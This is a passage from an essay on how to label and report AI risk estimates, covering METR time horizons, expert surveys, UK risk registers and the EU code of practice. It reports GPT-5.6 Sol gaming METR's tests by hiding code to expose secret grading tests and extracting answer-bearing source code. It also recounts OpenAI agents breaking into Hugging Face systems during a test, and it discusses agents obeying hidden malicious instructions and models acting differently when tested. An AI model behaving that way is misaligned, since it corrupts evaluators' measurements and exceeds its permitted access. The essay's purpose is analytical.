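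Still, a reader learns more about what the company believes from "very unlikely" than from "cannot rule out". A company can also publicly revise its verdict. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August document downgraded the company's February verdict and disclosed that filters meant to block bioweapons requests had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. A designation protects people only while its safeguards are running, so a label should include running safeguards among its stated conditions.

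### Reliability and uncertainty in METR's time horizons

The most widely quoted numbers about AI abilities are the "time horizons" published by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, has AI models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to how long a task takes people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time, and the 80% horizon as the length at which it predicts success 80% of the time.

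On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The percentages refer to the model's success rate on tasks of those lengths, so the 80% horizon is not a cautious estimate of the 50% horizon. The two would differ even if METR had tested the model on a million tasks and knew exactly how its success rate varied with task length.

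METR reports its uncertainty about the curve separately, with a 95% interval for the 50% horizon that runs from 110 minutes to 1,268 minutes (about 21 hours). The cautious estimate of the 50% horizon is therefore 110 minutes, about four times the 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The 80% horizon has its own interval, whose lower end must be below 27 minutes. Aircraft engineers also separate the success rate from the uncertainty in estimating it when they require a strength that 99% of the material exceeds, with 95% confidence.

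The relation between the two horizons follows from the shape of the curve. If t is the task length, h is the 50% horizon and s is a slope, the fitted chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^s)

For Opus 4.5, the chance of success is 50% on tasks that take 289 minutes (h) and 80% on tasks that take 27 minutes, which corresponds to a slope (s) of about 0.58. The same curve gives a task length for any level of reliability.

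| Chance of success | Task length for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 20% | About 52 hours |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 95% | About 2 minutes |
| 99% | About 7 seconds |

The last row is absurd, since no useful software task takes a person seven seconds. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because estimating one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could change the result. Aircraft engineers have the same difficulty when they need to show 99% reliability.

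Even an exact 80% horizon would not give a user the chance of success on a particular job. METR looked at GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its 50% horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again after a failure can help with a job like those in the mixed group, but not with one like those it always fails.

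### What the intervals leave out

METR reissued its estimates in January 2026, using 228 tasks instead of 170. The new 50% horizon for Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729 (METR, 2026). The top of the interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, still within the old interval of 68 to 281.

These intervals come from repeatedly resampling the tasks and the attempts, so they show how much the answer depends on which tasks METR chose. They do not allow for errors in the human times, although METR timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post by ErnestScribbler (2026), found that allowing for random error in the human times widens the intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between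 people could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For Opus 4.5 that would mean anything from 139 to 736 minutes, a range about as wide as the published interval. The growth rate was much more robust and moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is one blogger's reanalysis, with code mostly written by AI, so it deserves some caution, but its logic about growth is sound, because an error that multiplies every horizon equally leaves the growth rate unchanged.

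The shape of the curve is also open to question. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that each tenfold increase in human time adds the same amount of difficulty. The paper found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, so a model can go from 3 to 30 minutes far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The 80% horizon of 27 minutes is at the edge of the 2-to-30-minute range, where success hardly depends on length, so a small change in measured success can move the horizon a long way.

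### Three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret grading tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the 50% horizon in three ways.

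| How METR treated cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work because discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compared the spread to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds barefoot and over 3,000 in boots.

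METR did not call any of the three figures a robust measurement. Instead, it gave a central judgement that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. This is more helpful than choosing one of the three numbers, though readers can't check all the evidence for it. OpenAI also had a legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

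In a simpler, more typical case, METR estimated that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had a 50% time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. It concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement on its predecessors.

### Which end is the cautious one?

A company that wants to use GPT-5.6 Sol unsupervised should worry about overrating it, so its cautious figure is the low one. If cheating counts as failure, the lower end of the interval for the model's time horizon is 5 hours, and an 80% horizon would be lower still. A government concerned about misuse should worry about underrating the model, so its cautious figure is the high one, over 270 hours. Engineers similarly assume a beam's steel is weak when checking the beam and strong when checking the column beside it.

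METR's usual rule on cheating makes sense for the company, because software that passes its tests by reading the answers is useless. The rule is less obviously right for the government, because a model that breaks into the test environment has shown a skill that attackers want, even though it has not done the assigned task.

The cautious choice of reliability level also depends on the purpose. The 80% horizon is conservative for an employer, who bears the consequences of each failure, but an attacker may not mind failing. On the fitted curve, Opus 4.5 has a 20% chance of finishing a 52-hour task, and ten independent attempts would give an 89% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, as GPT-5's results show, so 89% is too high. Even so, an assessor who looked only at the 80% horizon, which is 27 minutes, could badly underestimate the danger.

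METR's work in November 2026 made the low end look more relevant for some kinds of work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models' abilities are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and the exponential trend continued for work that a computer can check. Results were weaker where success needs judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

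### A central estimate with a range

METR's other November report comes closer than most AI publications to giving a properly labelled pair of figures. METR staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and concluded that in October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On a single index of benchmark results, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported.

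METR gave the quantity, the period, a central figure and a pessimistic one. It also warned that its estimate could be wrong because the index measures tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real progress, and because the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR did not lead with a more dramatic figure from informal polls, in which Anthropic's staff guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. It treated those answers as very weak evidence.

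The report's weakness is that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors, so the public has to trust METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal. The figure has already changed minds about whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought it looked as if Anthropic had already crossed its own line for "dramatic acceleration". ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, AI that speeds up its own development.) She could argue this because METR had published a central estimate, which anyone can compare with a threshold.

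### What an average of experts hides

When there is no test for a risk, researchers ask experts for probabilities and report one number for the group. Suppose five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The median is 5% and the mean is 13.4%. If the most worried expert changed her answer from 50% to 90%, the median would stay at 5% but the mean would rise to 21.4%. Reporting the median keeps one extreme answer from distorting the summary, but it also hides the views of a minority who may be right.

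The median also depends on who is surveyed. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median probability of human extinction from AI this century was about 3% among AI experts and about 0.4% among superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey published in June 2026, gives means instead. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers over several rounds. For 18 of 24 risks, the panel estimated at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations carried on as usual.

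| Risk | Mean chance of catastrophe by late 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |

The intervals measure uncertainty about the panel's mean. A larger panel would narrow them even if its members disagreed just as much, so 26.4% represents neither a pessimistic expert's estimate nor the highest plausible risk.

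"Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of financial loss, or damage to civilisation such as the global collapse of democracy. Treating the first two thresholds as equivalent values a death at $100,000, while US regulators usually value one at over $10 million. An expert thinking about money could easily give 20% where one thinking about deaths would give 2%. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that panel members may have had different kinds of harm in mind, and that the thresholds for each kind may not be equally severe.

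The 24 figures cannot simply be combined, because the categories overlap. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI that helped someone make a bioweapon could belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons". If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 85%. If every risk described the same few disasters, it could be as low as 21.5%. The survey was not designed to show which figure is closer, and adding up its rows would not give a meaningful probability.

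The study labels its figures well. It states the period they cover, the conditions they assume and their intended use in setting priorities. A second set of answers assumes practical safeguards, and five risks are still above 10% in that set. Saeri and colleagues also state that the numbers summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies, and that 10% is only a reference level for comparing risks.

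### "AI 2027" and its readers

The AI Futures Project set its scenario *AI 2027* in roughly the year it thought most likely, although lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028.

In November 2026 two writers compared the *AI 2027* scenario with events and came to opposite conclusions. According to thezvi, METR's figure of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic put reality several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the scenario greatly overestimated the length of real research tasks that AI can do. At OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than the scenario implied.

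Both may have read their evidence correctly, since they looked at different companies and measured different things. One looked at how fast a company improves its models on well-defined tasks, and the other at the length of the jobs models can finish in messy everyday work. Naam used little Anthropic data because the company had not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. A detailed scenario contains dozens of such quantities, and some will turn out ahead of its forecast and others behind.

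Both writers also treated the scenario as a forecast, which its authors' own probabilities do not fully support. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028, so he gave at least an even chance to its arriving in 2028 or later, and a 2027 without AGI would not show that he was wrong. Naam's complaint is stronger against the group's later forecasts, which come with stated probabilities and which he also criticises.

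The early date is still a reasonable one to plan around. For a government that needs years to prepare, an early arrival is the dangerous case, so 2027 works as a cautious figure even though *AI 2027* uses it as a mode. For an investor who needs AI to start earning money soon, the cautious date is a late one. *AI 2027* had no label to show which of these uses its date suited, though Hine's finding about swine flu suggests that many readers would have taken the date for a prediction even with one.

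### AI in the UK's risk registers

The British government has a system for writing reasonable worst cases but mostly doesn't apply it to AI. The National Risk Register scores acute risks, meaning sudden events such as floods and attacks. The government classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that gradually wears down the economy, security or way of life.

The UK Government assesses chronic risks in a separate document, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which covers 26 risks, from climate change to fraud. It does not score likelihood or impact, because officials judged that such scores work less well for systemic, lasting problems. They instead used workshops and scenarios to explore possible futures, and stated that the analysis "is not about predicting the future". The document therefore gives neither a cautious figure nor a central estimate for AI.

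In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied that the existing edition already mentioned AI as a chronic risk, and that a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology included loss-of-control scenarios (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He gave no likelihood or impact for them. The 2026 edition, published that July, kept AI among the chronic risks.

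The UK government requires the department responsible for each acute risk to show how chronic risks, including AI, make it worse. This is sensible for cyber attacks, which AI can make faster and cheaper, because a separate entry for AI-assisted attacks might count the same event twice. But the public then can't see how much of the score for cyber attacks is due to AI.

The arrangement is harder to defend for loss of control. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while running a cybersecurity test. The break-in was far too small to qualify for the register, but it fit the government's definition of an acute risk as a sudden event with a beginning and an end. A larger one would need an emergency response, and departments normally write scenarios for such events so that hospitals and power companies can plan for them.

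The same member of Parliament also asked how the government coordinates preparations for losing control of AI. In his reply, also in Parallel Parliament, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan described research at the AI Security Institute and up to £27 million for work on making AI systems follow human intentions. He did not describe any plan for what departments would do if the research failed.

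## Which conventions could transfer to AI risk

Companies and governments that report on AI could borrow conventions from bankers, engineers, insurers, emergency planners or climate scientists. A convention works only if the AI risk resembles the risk it was developed for, and four questions help show whether it does.

1. Is there a defensible distribution? Assessors need reasons for saying how likely each outcome is, and informed critics should find those reasons respectable even if they disagree.
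2. Can anyone check the figure against outcomes? Supervisors can do this for a bank's value-at-risk, but not for a severe-pandemic scenario.
3. Is the cautious direction clear? Weak steel is the danger for a beam, and strong steel is the danger for the column beside it.
4. Does the label survive quotation? In 2009 many people heard "65,000 deaths" and took a planning figure for a prediction.

*An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) objects that much of what regulators discuss as AI "risk" is uncertainty, because people know neither what will happen nor how likely it is. *Dark Speculation* (2025) adds that nobody can list all the relevant events. Both objections are right about catastrophes that have never happened, but they are much weaker for everyday failures, which a company running millions of AI tasks can count.

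| Convention | Defensible distribution? | Checkable? | Clear direction? | Survives quotation? | Best use for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backtested quantile | Yes, for frequent events | Yes | Usually | Yes, if the probability is in the same sentence | Incident counts, failure rates, forecast dates |
| Tolerance bound | Needs only random sampling | Yes, by repeating the tests | Depends on what the test measures | Poorly, because "no failures" sounds like "safe" | Repeated tests |
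| Best estimate plus margin | Partly | Yes, from past errors | Yes, once the decision is known | Fairly well | Developers' risk reports |
| Set of planning scenarios | No | Partly, from near misses | Varies between scenarios | Poorly for the most severe | Government planning |
| Low-confidence high-end statement | No | No | Usually | Poorly | Catastrophic outcomes |

### Quantiles for things that happen often

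Suppose a company publishes a weekly forecast of the 95th percentile for the number of unauthorized actions its AI agents will take. If the forecasts are accurate, the count should exceed the published figure in 5% of weeks, or about 2.6 times a year. If the company is too optimistic, the count might exceed it in 20% of weeks, or about ten times a year. A regulator who investigates any company with six or more exceedances in a year would investigate an accurate forecaster in under 5% of years and the optimistic one in about 96%.

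A monthly figure is much harder to check. With 12 forecasts a year and a cut-off of three exceedances, the regulator would catch the optimistic company in only 44% of years.

Weeks are less independent than this arithmetic assumes. One flaw can affect every copy of a model at once, and companies replace their models every few months. A year of good results with an old model gives little evidence about a new one, just as a calm year in the markets gave banks little evidence about 2007. The regulator should therefore restart the count whenever a company releases a major new model, or at least show the new model's count separately.

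The company could also make its record look better by logging less. Outside reports would help expose that, but Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, found AI incident reports too scarce for robust statistics. Many incident databases are also voluntary and incompatible with one another, according to Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. For now, such quantiles would have to come from independently audited company logs.

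Dates are another good candidate. The European Union's voluntary code of practice helps developers of the most advanced models comply with its AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part. Under the code, developers should define tiers of dangerous capability and estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier they have reached. They may give the estimate as a range or a probability distribution.

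Suppose a developer makes ten forecasts, each giving a date before which a model has only a 10% chance of arriving. If models arrive early in four of the ten cases, the dates were probably too late, because accurate 10% chances would produce four or more early arrivals only about 1% of the time.

Backtesting fails for catastrophes. If the true chance of an AI catastrophe were 1% a year, the chance of getting through a decade without one would be 90%. At 5% a year it would still be 60%, so ten years without a catastrophe would barely help anyone choose between the two figures.

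Extrapolating from small incidents doesn't solve the problem either, because estimates of the far tail depend on assumptions that small incidents can't test. Murray and Barrett's team say that their method captures experts' uncertainty about the average and probably understates total risk when losses have a fat tail. They recommend modelling tail risks separately.

### Bounds from repeated tests

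A tester who sees no failures in 299 independent trials can claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%, using the same arithmetic as aircraft engineers. This result is respectable for a small product but weak for a service that handles a million requests a day, which could still fail nearly 10,000 times a day. Showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

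The claim also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Suppose a developer tests an agent on 299 ordinary office requests and the agent never fails. But in real use, one request in ten contains hidden malicious instructions, and the agent obeys them 20% of the time. Its real failure rate is 2%, twice the supposed limit. If the developer had drawn the 299 tests at random from real requests, the chance of seeing no failures would have been about 1 in 420.

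Near-duplicate trials cause a similar problem. If the 299 tests are rewordings of ten basic requests, they may provide little more evidence than ten trials, and ten trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 26%.

Random sampling doesn't represent attackers, who search for the one request that works. A capable model may also notice that it is being tested and behave differently. The EU code partly accounts for both problems. It calls for testing against people trying to defeat the safeguards, and suggests that developers document how the test environment differs from the real world. A published bound should include that description, for example: "fewer than 1% failures, at 95% confidence, on requests sampled from last month's customers, excluding deliberate attacks."

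Developers need to be careful when they test for dangerous abilities, because careless testing produces reassuring results. A "clean" trial in these tests is one in which the model fails to do something harmful. If testers give the model poor tools or too little time, 299 failed attempts are better evidence of a weak test than of a model that lacks the ability.

Repeated tests can't establish the very low failure rates that some industries require. Murray and Barrett's team cite a US aviation rule under which failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely must happen less than once per billion flight hours. Demonstrating this by testing alone, at 95% confidence, would take about three billion flight hours without such a failure, or roughly 342,000 years for one aircraft. Engineers in such fields instead combine the failure rates of a system's parts. But Wisakanto,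 Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that modern AI systems do not break down into parts with known failure rates. Tolerance bounds can therefore support modest claims about AI, such as "below 1%", but not near-certainty.

### An estimate and a margin in developers' reports

The EU code already contains most of what a developer would need to copy the insurers' convention. Developers who follow the code estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, then decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin included in that decision. The margin must allow for the possibility that the model improves after testing, that the tests missed some of its abilities, and that users get around the safeguards.

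Suppose a developer sets a tier at 50 solved tasks out of 100 expert hacking problems. Its report could say:

- best estimate of the new model's score: 31
- margin for abilities that the tests missed: 8
- margin for updates over the next six months: 5
- cautious figure: 44, which is below the tier

A reader who thinks 8 is too small can replace it, just as anyone can recalculate an insurer's risk margin at a different rate. If outside testers later get the same model to score 45, the shortfall was 14 instead of 8. After a dozen models, the developer could publish all these shortfalls and choose a margin that would have covered nine out of ten, much as hurricane forecasters use their past errors. The code asks for something close to this when it tells developers to consider the "historical accuracy of similar assessments".

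Separating the cautious figure from the central estimate would also improve precautionary designations. A company that says it "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed a threshold could add whether its best estimate is above or below that threshold.

The figure of 44 measures ability, though, and solving test problems is a long way from causing damage in the world. The code doesn't require developers to quantify that gap, since a risk estimate may be a word such as "moderate". Developers also don't have to state the margin as a number.

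Its rules also require less disclosure to the public than to officials. The European Commission's AI Office receives a full report, including the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's justification would stop holding. This requirement is valuable, and the British winter scenario of July 2020 would have been much safer with such a warning. But the public gets only a summary, and only if publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The AI Office could fix this without changing the method by asking developers to list the estimate and the margin separately in the summary.

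### Several scenarios for governments

Governments have to prepare hospitals, banks and power companies for events that no company's statistics cover, so they need scenarios. Relying on a single worst-case scenario could mislead them about AI, as it did about COVID-19.

Suppose officials plan only for a severe case, in which a hostile state steals a powerful model and attacks with it. They would keep the developer's own service running, because switching it off would not stop the attacker and would take AI tools away from the people defending hospital networks. In a milder case, the developer's own agents run out of control on its servers, and the right response is to switch the service off at once. Officials who had rehearsed only the severe case would hesitate to do that.

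A useful set of scenarios can be small. In cybersecurity, Murray and Barrett's team started with 560 possible combinations of attackers, targets and methods. They dropped implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-defended military targets, and built models for nine representative combinations. They admit that this selection leans towards attacks that have happened before and might miss something new, such as an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with an AI-written worm.

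*Dark Speculation* suggests reducing that bias by having one group write plausible catastrophe scenarios before a separate exercise attaches losses and probabilities to them, then repeating the process. Writing the scenarios first keeps people from dropping one merely because it is hard to quantify. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that a single AI risk may consist of several interacting scenarios, none of them dominant.

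Officials can partly check such scenarios even if the disaster never comes. For instance, a scenario for runaway agents assumes how many hours a company takes to notice the problem and stop it. Officials can compare that assumption with the times recorded in smaller events, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. They should also publish a rough probability for each scenario, or at least an order of magnitude.

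### A high-end statement for catastrophe

There is no relevant historical data on loss of control, so a published 95th percentile for it would be mostly invented. The IPCC's treatment of ice-sheet collapse is a better model. Assessors can describe the outcome, set out what would have to happen first, say that they have low confidence, and report this separately from the figures they can defend.

AI risk assessors can give a rough probability instead of leaving it blank. Wisakanto and colleagues use bands that span orders of magnitude, such as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000", and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. A band like this can be enough to make a decision, as the range of expert estimates was for the council's sea-wall foundations.

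For some risks, the absence of past events gives an upper bound on their rate. Murray and Barrett's team mention the lack of biological attacks in recent years. As an illustration, 30 years without an event of some kind implies, at 95% confidence, a rate below about 9.5% a year if the rate was constant. But that evidence comes from years when attackers had no advanced AI, so it doesn't bound the future rate.

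Unlike the IPCC, AI assessors have no agreed likely range to print beside a low-confidence scenario, which would dominate any document if it appeared alone. They should therefore publish it alongside something they can measure, such as losses from confirmed incidents.

### What the recent proposals ask for

Most developers publish limits on what a model may be able to do, but few publish limits on the harm it may cause. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers the policies of companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and finds that most of these policies define dangerous capability thresholds. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, describes risk thresholds, which limit harm. For example, a developer might require that a model not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage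 by more than a given number of percentage points. Risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds, since harm is what people care about, but they are harder to apply.

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which questioned 166 experts in 2024, notes at the outset that nobody yet knows which thresholds are appropriate or how to set them.

| Proposal | What developers would report | Adoption |
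|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (2025) | Probability and severity of each systemic risk, in words or numbers, and a safety margin | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in 2025, and Meta declined |
| Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) | The chance that yearly damage exceeds a stated sum, linked to the model's test scores | The research group SaferAI applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack |
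| Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) | A report card with likelihood and severity bands for each risk, and the assumptions behind them | Available as a workbook for developers, evaluators and regulators |
| Risk thresholds | The largest increase in harm that the developer will accept | Companies' policies rely mainly on capability thresholds |

The grades in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) show that practice is far from these proposals. One framework, which uses the same level names as OpenAI's policy (High and Critical), scored 9% for its method of modelling risk. The graders wanted the company to explicitly estimate the probability and size of harm for each risk and publish the results.

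SaferAI's method is the most developed attempt to do this. For each kind of attack, analysts multiply four quantities. With invented numbers, 100 criminal groups that each make 20 attempts a year, succeed 2% of the time and cause £500,000 of damage per success would cause £20 million of damage a year. The analysts first estimate these values for attackers without AI, then ask experts how each would change if attackers had an AI able to solve a particular test problem. If AI raised all four values by half, yearly damage would rise about fivefold, to £101 million, even though no single change would look alarming.

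Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them. A computer then draws values at random from these ranges many times to produce a distribution of yearly damage, from which anyone can read a median or a 90th percentile.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) found that the AI of the time raised the estimated risk in seven of nine cyberattack scenarios. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario, and the other estimates came from a language model simulating several experts. In that one scenario, the simulated experts gave a lower total risk than the humans and were less uncertain, especially about more capable AI. A 90th percentile from the simulated panel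 would therefore look cautious but might fall well below the human panel's.

### A specimen statement

A developer could combine a quantile with a low-confidence scenario as follows. **The company, its model and every number in this specimen are invented.**

> We estimate the losses that UK organisations will report between 1 January and 31 March from cyberattacks in which investigators confirm that the attacker used Model X. Losses are as likely to be above £20 million as below it (the median), and their average over all the outcomes we can model is £70 million (the mean). The median is meant for picturing a typical quarter, and the mean for budgets and insurance. Our cautious figure is £150 million (the 90th percentile), which losses have a 1 in 10 chance of exceeding. It is meant for deciding how much emergency help for victims to have ready. These figures leave out a low-confidence scenario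 in which copies of Model X spread across several cloud companies, nobody can stop them for three weeks, hospitals and payment systems fail, and losses reach £10–50 billion. Our assessors do not agree on its probability, and their estimates for this quarter run from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200. The scenario is meant for testing emergency plans and is not a forecast. The figures above apply only while our misuse filters stay on, nobody steals the model, and we release no stronger version. If any of this changes, we will withdraw them and publish new ones. Losses exceeded our cautious figure in one of the last eight quarters.

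Most readers want to know how much extra damage the model causes, but nobody can observe the world without the model. Confirmed losses are a narrower measure, and they miss many attacks because investigators often can't tell which tools a criminal used. But outsiders can add them up and compare the total with the forecast. Over 20 quarters, losses should exceed the forecast's 90th percentile about twice. Exceeding it five or more times would suggest that the figure was too low, because losses would exceed a correct figure that often only about 4% of the time.

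The invented losses follow a lognormal distribution, like the council's storm damage. A government that wanted a national total could add several developers' means, as long as their reports didn't count the same attacks. It couldn't add their 90th percentiles, because the developers are unlikely to all have an unusually bad quarter at once unless a common cause affects them.

The words "left out of the figures above" matter more than any number in the specimen. Multiplying the scenario's losses by the assessors' probabilities gives an expected loss of £100,000 to £250 million a quarter. Adding the low end would barely change the £70 million mean, while adding the high end would more than quadruple it. A developer who included the scenario in the mean without saying so would be choosing a value from that range for the reader.

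### Objections

*The upper percentile may reflect disagreement among experts rather than uncertainty.* SaferAI's method pools experts by taking an equal share of simulated draws from each. Suppose four experts each expect losses close to £10 million and a fifth has a median of £1 billion. The pooled 90th percentile is £1 billion, because the fifth expert has 20% of the weight and half of that lies above his median. But none of the five thinks there is a 10% chance of losses above £1 billion, since four think such losses almost impossible and the fifth puts the chance at 50%.

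This disagreement is a source of uncertainty for an outsider who can't tell which expert is right, so the pooled figure has some meaning. However, it is fragile, since replacing one panel member could cut it a hundredfold. The remedy is to publish each expert's estimates beside the pooled figure, without names if necessary. Murray and Quarks's team similarly argue for using numbers because they let experts find exactly where they disagree. A narrow spread can also mislead, because people who read the same papers can agree and be wrong.

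Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty, especially when officials use them to compare different kinds of risk or allocate money. "A 3.7% chance" of something that has never happened implies too much precision. But vague words are ambiguous, as the eightfold gap between two reasonable readings of "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely" showed. Bands and round numbers are clearer than such words and imply less precision than exact figures.

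Numbers also make mistakes easier to notice. To test their reviewers, Murray and Barrett's team secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, and he objected to all three. This was one expert in a field with plenty of data, so the test is weak evidence that reviewers would catch errors in estimates of less familiar risks. Numerical forecasts can also be checked against what happens. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses don't change, someone has to explain why, whereas a prediction of "significant" harm is compatible with almost any result.

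The EU code lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that they must define the criteria beforehand, so they can't loosen them when a launch approaches. But they could still set a lenient limit from the start and keep it. Bank supervisors set the 99% level and let banks build the models, which seems a better arrangement. A regulator could likewise require every developer to report a median, a mean and a 90th percentile, and leave the modelling to them.

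Even when the percentile is fixed, a company can bias the distribution it is taken from. A public record of outcomes that exceeded the reported figure and review by independent assessors protect against this, but assessors in AI are not always independent. Ziosi and colleagues describe audits in which the developer chooses and pays the assessor, sets the scope and may be able to veto publication of bad results. They list proposed remedies, including pooled funding, regulators who rotate auditors between companies, and a legal right to publish critical findings. The EU code goes some way towards the last of these. Evaluators who receive access to a released model and follow the developer's disclosure rules have to wait at most 30 business days to publish, unless publishing would make the risk materially worse.

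*Journalists will quote the cautious figure alone.* Someone will print "AI firm warns of £50 billion disaster". The specimen tries to limit the damage by giving each number's probability, or saying that it has none, in the same sentence as the number. If a journalist shortens "a 1 in 10 chance that losses will exceed £150 million" to "losses could exceed £150 million", the result is vague but true. The scenario has no such protection, and the wind experiments suggest that some readers' expectations will shift towards it even if they also see the median.

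Leaving the scenario out would be worse than publishing one that some people misread, because emergency planners need it and a confidential scenario can leak, as Britain's COVID-19 winter scenario did in 2020. Before publishing the statement, a developer or regulator can find out how people misread it by showing two or three versions to a few hundred readers and asking what losses they expect.
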